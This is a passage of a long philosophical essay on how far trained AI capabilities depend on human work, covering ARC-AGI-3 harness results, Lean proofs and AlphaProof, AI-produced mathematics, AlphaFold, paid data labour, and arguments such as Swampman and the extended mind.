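Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni studied such signals directly in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016). One network received two photographs, with one marked as the target, and sent a single symbol to another network, which had to pick the target. Both got a reward if the choice was right. The symbols had no meaning at the start, but the pair learned to succeed almost every time. The networks received the photographs through an image-recognition network trained on pictures people had labelled, so the experiment did have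 some human input. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found in 2018 that agents of this kind could also play the game with pictures of random noise, so their symbols need not have stood for anything like "dog" or "boat".

Such codes are as arbitrary as the levers. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 3,628,800 ways to give each object its own symbol, and all work perfectly. If two pairs of agents each learn one at random, a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will agree on only one object in ten on average. Agents trained from scratch can therefore form their own conventions, but this doesn't help them understand anyone else's. The language models in the naming game, by contrast, chose among letters that people can read.

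### Learning a convention from the people who use it

The rules of Hanabi determine the score, as those of Go do, but whether "blue" is a good hint depends on what the partner will take it to mean. The standard for playing Hanabi well with people therefore depends on a human practice beyond the rules of the game, while the standard for playing it well with a copy of oneself doesn't. This kind of dependence holds even without the philosophical argument that norms need a community, because a hint that the partner misunderstands lowers the score.

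Part of this ability also originates with people. Arbitrary conventions are facts about people that could have been different, so a system can learn them only from people or from the traces they leave. The strong claim is therefore true of this part of the ability. It isn't true of everything that makes a good partner, since Strouse and colleagues' agent learned to adapt before it had encountered any people.

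A system can also learn how people behave by interacting with them instead of from a corpus. Diplodocus needed records of human games, but a newcomer to the lever game could watch which lever its partner pulled and choose the same one next time. In Overcooked, an agent can learn its partner's habits while they cook. This works when the partner's actions are easy to see and mistakes do little harm. A system could in principle learn how solicitors write by sending them letters and reading their replies, but its mistakes would harm its first clients.

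## Tools, software and human labour in deployed systems

An experimenter can remove something from a system and see what the system can no longer do. For most deployed systems, there is only a record of what developers and users supplied. That record shows what the system used but not which parts it needed. Similarly, if a lawyer always translates with a glossary open, nobody can tell how well she would do without it. Occasionally somebody tests the same model in two different set-ups, which comes closer to an experiment.

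### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed the games to need only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. It tested them on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

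ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what they give the model from its earlier work. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the software around it passes something on. The Standard harness passes on the notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Suppose a model works out on move 30 that a lever opens a gate only when the player faces west. If the model writes down only "lever opens gate", in the Standard harness it will have to rediscover that the direction matters.

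The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer. The table gives scores as percentages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once its harness kept its reasoning.

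Astra therefore relies on software that people wrote to get its high score when it runs. But this software only improves the model's memory and gives no hints about the games, so it contains no information about how people play. The human testers had their own memory but no scratch pad.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building harnesses, claims a still larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the leaderboard and 99.95% in the toolkit's own harness. The second figure comes from a supplier testing its own product and needs independent confirmation.

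Astra also made tools for itself. In a third harness that let it run code, it faced a maze with guards and wrote one program to find routes, one for the combat rules, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. It wrote them in Python, which people designed, but nobody had written a program for that maze. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Whether the tools are part of the system depends on where one draws its boundary.

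Other tools do supply human knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model scored 24.8% on this test without tools and 35.2% with Python and web search. The gain combines the effects of Python, which does calculations, and web search, which finds pages that people have written. Testing the model with each tool separately would show more clearly how far it relied on people's writing.

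### A proof checker and its library

Much recent AI mathematics uses Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces Lean's history from 2013, when its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. If *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*, the person can use *m* + *n* as the *r* for the sum. They then have to show that *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*), and they can write a single word that tells Lean to do the algebra. A large part of Lean expands this word into elementary steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic.

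Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that only Lean's kernel has to be trustworthy. It doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how many failed attempts came first. Lean can therefore provide the checkable reward that reinforcement learning needs.

Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that contributors have already written in the language, instead of starting from the axioms. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) names Mathlib as his main reason for using Lean. For a long proof, an organiser may draw up a "blueprint" that shows every statement and which others it relies on, so that volunteers can each take a piece. The Simons Foundation describes a 2025 workshop where 57 young researchers worked on such pieces and completed a proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how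 primes become rarer among larger numbers. Anyone can now reuse the smaller results they proved along the way.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used both Lean and Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training, which had four stages:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of program code and mathematical text.
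2. It then learned from about 300,000 individual proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.
3. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions each, which produced about 80 million statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements with a search like AlphaZero's. Lean checked its attempts, and reinforcement learning made the successful steps more likely.

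A faulty translation was still useful for practice, because it was a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or refute.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking up to three days. A second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

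Lean's kernel checked AlphaProof's proofs during training, much as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. AlphaProof also learned from the human-written proofs in Mathlib, which were like records of expert games, but it may not have needed them.

Some of the largest recent projects in Lean depend on human text because they translate mathematics that people had already written. In September 2026, an Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the proof's source as a 1995 exposition of the original proof. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that a company's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

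### Theorems that nobody had proved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and a result took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

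OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. One contained a sign error that also affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The others depend on human readers to check them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious. One of the best-known results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the result simplified his own work, but he doesn't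 know whether anyone understands the proof (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026, relaying a Financial Times article).

Even a proof in Lean needs some checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about one:

- Does the theorem in the code express what its author claims to have proved?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that theorem and not a different one?
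- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

If the code defines a kind of number so strictly that none exist, the statement that all such numbers are prime is true and trivial to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the OpenAI collection for this kind of problem.

A related problem arose with OpenAI's solution, released in September, to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

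Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Someone would have to search the literature for each of the 372 groups to rule out an earlier published result.

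There is no such doubt about the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct on all four of Xena's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have chosen an easier one.

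Compared with the 722 manuscripts, this is much stronger evidence that a trained model can help produce something that isn't in the human record. But a person was involved throughout. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps.

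According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people created. Sutherland makes a similar point in Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

Lean keeps an unusually exact record of what a proof relies on. The Riemann proof depends directly only on Mathlib, and beyond that on Lean's standard axioms. But Lean records only logical dependence, so Stepanov's paper doesn't have to appear in the record even though his idea guided the search. The record can also make human work look more necessary than it was, because a system might have rebuilt the parts of Mathlib it needed from the axioms.

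The record for the 722 manuscripts is much thinner. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the model had. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some of the questions are very specific or go against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspect that the model posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people contributed less to these results than the figure of 4,000 posed problems suggests. People may have contributed more to the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas,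 which OpenAI denies.

These results are evidence against the view that a model can only repeat what people have written. They don't show that a model could reach such theorems without starting from human definitions, techniques and problems.

The standard for this work is partly independent of people, because the axioms and the statement determine whether a proof is valid, and a program can check it. People still had to judge that Mathlib's statement is the one Riemann meant. They also decide what is worth proving, since Lean will certify uninteresting results too. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich gave the Simons Foundation the example of 17 plus 18 equalling 35.

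The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the prize rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Acceptance may be slow because Alpöge's machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and he has published no version that a person could read.

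### Protein structures and a disputed enzyme

In biology, the standard for a correct prediction comes from nature. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained the second version of the system on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020.

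Researchers had worked out these structures by experiment, often from how protein crystals scatter X-rays. At the archive's rough estimate of $100,000 each, repeating the work would cost about $17 billion. Leading journals came to require authors to deposit their structures in the archive, so it also results from a social practice.

AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. Before it predicts a protein's shape, it searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change in one has to fit the other.

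In 2020, AlphaFold entered a contest whose organisers hold back newly determined protein structures. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold's training depended heavily on people, but the correctness of its predictions doesn't, because a prediction that matches a protein's real shape would be correct even if every biologist disagreed. A legal translator depends on people both for its training and for the standard that makes a translation correct.

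AlphaFold may not have needed all fifty years of deposits in the archive. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) built an open copy called OpenFold and trained it on random samples of the data. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, its accuracy early in training was almost as good as with all the data. Even these small samples, however, came from decades of laboratory work.

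In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen gave a different account in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true if Claude took a step the group had not taken, but they conflict if the findings the group shared already contained the discovery. A dated record of what the researchers gave the model and what it produced could settle this. If the Copenhagen account is right, the result depended on four years of human laboratory work that reached the model while it was in use.

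### People who write, grade and build

People also produce much of what models learn from after pretraining. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This work has since become an industry. Reuters reported that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and that a competitor, Scale AI, had about $870 million.

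In October 2025, the recruitment company Mercor told TechCrunch that it paid more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That averages about $50 a day per contractor, or 35 minutes' work, so most of them presumably work only occasionally. By contrast, TIME found in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

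As models have improved, developers have turned to specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. In mathematics, specialists may also have to grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems from leading mathematicians and notes that the answers are hard to verify without expert review.

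Companies also pay people to build training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, with tasks and a program that checks whether a model has completed them. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Testing also relies on human labour. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, to find out how well humans play ARC-AGI-3.

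Most of these figures come from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources, and the industry changes fast. They show that developers find human work worth buying, but not that nothing could replace it. Developers replace some of it when they can, as the Olmo 3 team did with human rankings. At Axiom, the company behind the Stacks Project translation, one of the in-house Lean experts at first had to teach the agents what good mathematical writing looks like. Carina Hong, Axiom's founder and chief executive, told Mehta that the agents have since developed this taste on their own, though she was describing her own company's product.

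### Models that write the code

Models have also taken over some of the work of building models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures how much code Claude wrote, not how many of the decisions it made. A solicitor might have a system draft 80% of the words in her letters and still decide whom to write to and what to ask for. OpenAI similarly says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems carry out well-defined research tasks but people still set its research priorities.

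If later models train on code that Claude wrote, it will be harder to trace how their capabilities originally depended on human work. In use, Claude depends less than before on people to type code, but its dependence on them to choose what to work on has so far fallen much less.

### The communities that supplied the text

Programmers used to write many of their explanations on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. Language models learned from these pages, and many programmers now ask a model instead. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar forums in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with forums about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow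 fell by about 25% relative to these forums. The decline extended beyond poor or repetitive posts.

In *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), the software writer Gergely Orosz traces the fall in new questions on Stack Overflow back to 2014, well before ChatGPT, though it became much steeper after ChatGPT's release. By May 2025, the monthly number of new questions had fallen to about its 2009 level.

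Other communities have held up better. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no comparable fall in Reddit's forums for programmers. They suggest that people go there partly for each other's company, which a chatbot doesn't replace. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than a year before. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, but the fall in page views doesn't show that this has happened.

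A smaller Stack Overflow matters most for information that nobody can work out from old answers, such as how a new version of a program behaves, because fewer people now post what they find. Official manuals cover some of this, and a model with a harness can run the program to find out. Programmers still ask questions and report what worked, but many do so in private conversations with chatbots, which the chatbot companies can collect but other people can't read.

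Mathematicians disagree about whether to keep supplying material. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about AI and want far more of mathematics in Lean. But they warn that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

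## Whether a trained capability can be called individual or pre-social

Someone could accept that a translation model learned its abilities from the work of millions of writers and still say that the abilities belong to the model once training is over, just as a woman's French is her own no matter who taught her.

### The duplicate argument

A model's weights are a list of numbers in a file. Suppose a faulty machine fills a disk with random digits and happens to produce a file identical to that of a trained translation model. The two files would give the same output for every input if run in the same software with the same settings. The random file has all the trained model's dispositions, even though it wasn't produced by learning from people. So these dispositions can't consist in having learned from people.

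Coin tosses will never produce the weights of a trained model by chance. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 512 billion bits, so the odds of matching them all are about one in 10 to the power of 154 billion. The argument only requires that such a match be possible, because it is about what an ability consists in, not how anyone could get one.

For the same reason, it shows little about dependence in origin. The trained model learned from human text, so the weak claim still applies to it. The chance file is a counterexample to the strong claim only if turning up by luck counts as acquiring an ability, and people who make that claim are talking about learning.

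The argument also does not remove dependence in standard. If another community used the same board and legal moves as Go players but awarded the game to whoever held less territory, AlphaGo Zero, run from the same file, would make the same moves and lose almost every game. The file contains a tendency to make certain moves, which is a skill only under rules that reward those moves. Likewise, a tendency to turn some strings of letters into others is an ability to translate only where people use those strings as Spanish and English.

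The argument about dependence in use assumes the surrounding software is already in place. Before a language model can process a letter, a program has to turn each piece of text into a number, using a table the developers prepared. With a different table or network design, the same weights would produce gibberish.

### What a history might add

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Davidson thought Swampman could come to think and mean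 things, but only after building up a history of dealing with the world.

If Davidson is right, the duplicate argument works for dispositions but not for meaning. The "Peano" in the chance file would refer to no one, like the pattern the ants made in the sand, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen can trace a trained model's "Peano" back through its training text to the man. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) makes a similar point without relying on chance. It describes two physically identical thinkers that deal only in text, one on Earth and one on Putnam's planet, where a different liquid fills the rivers. They produce the same sentences about "water" but refer to different liquids. If this is also true of language models, nobody could tell what a model's words refer to by examining its weights alone.

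A trained model has a causal history, since its training text changed its weights and people wrote much of that text about things they had dealt with. The blog post *The Swampman in the Machine* (2025) calls the language model itself a "Swampman of Language", on the grounds that it has a replica of people's knowledge without the causal history behind it, but this description fits the chance file much better.

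Some philosophers think that a history of selection gives mental states their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains Ruth Millikan's version with a frog that snaps at small dark things. According to Millikan, the frog's visual state represents food, because the system that uses this state persisted by helping earlier frogs get food. Training might supply a comparable history, since it keeps weight changes that reduce error.

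The content that such a history would give is harder to determine. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that the state that sends them up the hill represents the absence of predators, not the colour red. A model trained on human ratings raises the same problem, because a state that led to approved answers might represent what is true or only what raters like.

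Other philosophers find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts. Davidson's own theory gives them some support. He also held that an interpreter can work out what a speaker means from what he says and when he says it, and an interpreter could do this with Swampman. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that the thought experiment sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a compromise in which Swampman's states can have content, but only if they persist for some causal reason that gives them a function. On this view, the chance file might gain the history it needs if a law firm tested it and kept it because it translated well.

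The duplicate argument is therefore convincing about capabilities, but it doesn't settle whether a system means anything by its words.

### Notebooks, charts and proof checkers

Even if dispositions belong to whatever has them, one still has to decide where that thing ends. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

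Clark and Chalmers argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened inside, we should count it as thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers add conditions so that not every library book qualifies. In their example, Otto's notebook meets these conditions because he always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

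The parts of a model's harness meet these conditions to different degrees. Memory is most like Otto's notebook. For example, the software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning was always available and returned only what the model had produced. Search resembles the notebook less, because strangers wrote the pages and the model may have good reason to reject them. A proof checker doesn't store beliefs, but the parity principle still favours including it. If a mathematician checked every step of a proof in her head, we would call that part of her thinking, and Lean does the same job for a model.

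Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers infer that a tool is part of a person's thinking from its close connection to her. A diver can't stay down for an hour without a tank of air, but the tank isn't one of her organs. Robert Rupert adds that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For instance, people remember a word better if they came up with it than if they only read it. He suggests that thinking relies heavily on tools but stays in the head. Clark has replied that such details don't matter, because a Martian whose memory worked differently could still have beliefs.

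The critics seem right that needing a tool doesn't make it part of the mind. But whether Lean and its library count as part of the system affects only the kind of dependence one reports, not the amount of human work involved. If they count as part of the system, it no longer depends on them in use, but more of it has a human origin because many people wrote the library. If they count as outside help, the system contains less human work but can't prove theorems in this way without them.

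In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins starts from a group instead of one person's mind. He describes how the crew of an American naval ship kept track of its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone to another sailor, who wrote them in a log. A plotter drew the directions as lines on a chart, and the ship's position was where the lines crossed. The method depended on the chart, which combined the measurements of surveyors the crew had never met and let the plotter draw lines instead of doing difficult calculations.

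On one voyage, the ship's main compass failed, and the crew had to use a magnetic compass and add four numbers to work out the direction of each landmark. In an invented example, a compass heading of 40 degrees, corrections of 2 and 14 degrees, and a landmark 100 degrees to the right of the bow give a direction of 156 degrees. After many attempts, the crew settled into a stable way of dividing the calculation among themselves, which nobody had planned.

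Hutchins attributes the ability to navigate to the whole arrangement, including the chart, but this doesn't imply that the chart thinks. In Wallis's example, he opens the fridge, sees a packet of gnocchi and cooks it with hardly any thought. He can do this because other people made the food, the pan and the tap, and because he had already been to the supermarket. Similarly, the ability to produce a translation that a client can rely on may belong to a model, a glossary and a lawyer together, even if the model can draft the translation by itself.

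### One model as a society

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim that a single model already works like a group. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. They call this a "society of thought" and argue that it helps the models solve hard problems.

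The societies of thought paper tested two reasoning models and four ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for conversational features in their working. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question followed by an answer than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same base. Gemini also estimated how many distinct perspectives each piece of working contained. A commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, gives averages read off a chart of about 2.9 for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the others.

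To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a smaller model that goes with conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern made the model's working less conversational but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%.

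They also trained small models on these puzzles with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and the right format but not conversation. Questions and conflicting perspectives still became more common. In another test, some models first learned from worked solutions written as dialogues and others from solutions written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model that started with dialogues got about 38% of puzzles right, compared with 28% for one that started with monologues. According to the commentary, the two Qwen versions ended up almost equal. The gap persisted with a Llama model, where after 150 steps the dialogue version got 40% right and the monologue version about 18%.

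This is fairly good evidence that conversational reasoning can help a model, but not that it explains most of reasoning models' advantage. According to the commentary, conversational behaviour accounted for about 20% of that advantage in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis. The experiment with "Oh!" doesn't settle whether conversation caused the improvement, because strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results more often. The abstract for the ICML conference version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* still reports faster improvement than in base models but no longer mentions the comparison with monologues.

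None of this shows that there are several agents in the model. A solicitor deciding whether to settle a case may write, "But what if he refuses? Then we go to trial", and she is still one person. Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could count the speakers in transcripts of real debates. It did well, but every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether Gemini would count one person arguing with herself as one speaker. The voices in a model's working also come from the same weights, and each new sentence can draw on everything written before it, so the voices can't hold separate information as solicitors on opposite sides of a case do.

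Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. The commentary adds a simpler possibility, that the model has learned to repeat phrases that are useful for reasoning. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) distinguishes simulated debate within one model from discussion between several agents. Agents that run separately are better candidates for a society, even if they share weights, because each can have its own record of what has happened.

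The word "society" can also mislead. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that human intelligence comes from many simple parts working together. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) explains that each of these parts was competent only within a narrow domain, whereas the agents in recent systems are reasoners themselves. A society in Minsky's sense makes up a single individual, so finding such a society inside a model wouldn't show that the model's abilities aren't individual.

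*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims that intelligence is social at every scale. It argues that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge build up over generations, and that writing and bureaucracy then turned social intelligence into institutions. Its example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. Evans and his colleagues think language models continue this sequence, and they expect future agents to split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine the results.

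Two of them, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, had earlier described a social element between a model and its user. In *The Model Is The Message* (2022), they argued that the chatbot LaMDA was modelling what its user thought of it, and that its "personality" came largely from the prompt and the conversation.

Evans and colleagues cite the work on reasoning models as evidence that models rediscover the social nature of reasoning "through optimization pressure alone". But the models had already learned from human text, including many conversations, and reinforcement learning may simply have made them use a helpful pattern from that text more often. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a base model trained on text without dialogue. If conversational reasoning still appeared, the case for rediscovery would be much stronger.

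The broader claim that all intelligence is collective by nature covers several different things. Knowledge builds up over generations, which is a reason to think that abilities depend on people for their origin. The scribe's accounts and Hutchins's ship show that an institution can do what no member can do alone. Neither example rules out members having abilities of their own, since the scribe could presumably count sacks of grain by himself. And if the broader claim is true, calling a system's intelligence collective doesn't distinguish a self-taught Go program from a translator.

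### Four cases

The table applies the distinctions to AlphaGo Zero, a language model that translates a solicitor's letter, AlphaProof, and Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero. It leaves out computers and electricity, which all four need.

| | Go program | Translator | Theorem prover with Lean | Diplomacy negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent in origin | On the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent in standard | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
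| Dependent in use | No | Not for a draft | On Lean | On other players |
| Individual: located in one system | Yes | Yes | Depends on the boundary | Yes |
| Individual: exercised alone | Yes | For a draft | Not without Lean | No |
| Individual: acquired alone | Apart from the rules | No | No | No |
| Pre-social in time | Apart from the rules | No | No | No |
| Pre-social in explanation | No | No | Mostly | No |

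Several of these entries are open to dispute:

- **Go program, origin.** The rules are an artefact, but not a record of how people play.
- **Go program, standard.** A mathematician could define the game without mentioning players, and whether a position is winning would then be a matter of logic. But the same moves would be bad ones among the people who award the game for less territory, so calling them good Go means referring to the rules that Go players share.
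- **Translator, use.** A draft needs nobody else present, but a translation that a client can rely on needs a lawyer.
- **Theorem prover, origin.** The weak claim is true because AlphaProof learned from human proofs, whether or not it needed them.
- **Theorem prover, standard and explanation.** Human judgement comes in only when people decide whether the formal statement is the one they meant, though a follower of Kripke would say that even the rules of logic need a community.
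- **Theorem prover, location.** AlphaProof uses Lean throughout its search, so one can reasonably attribute the ability to the pair.
- **Negotiator, use.** A Go program can play against itself and still be playing Go well. Cicero's ability is to negotiate with people, and it can't do that unless they are there.
- **Negotiator, location.** Negotiating takes at least two, but a skilled negotiator takes her skill from one table to the next, as Cicero did over 40 games with different opponents.

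The Go program's ability is the strongest candidate for being called individual, but it isn't pre-social in the sense that matters for explanation, because one can't explain it without mentioning social practices. By contrast, the theorem prover learned from people, but one can explain most of what makes its proofs correct without mentioning them. The terms "individual" and "pre-social" are therefore not much use unless one says which sense one means.

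### Copying without upbringing

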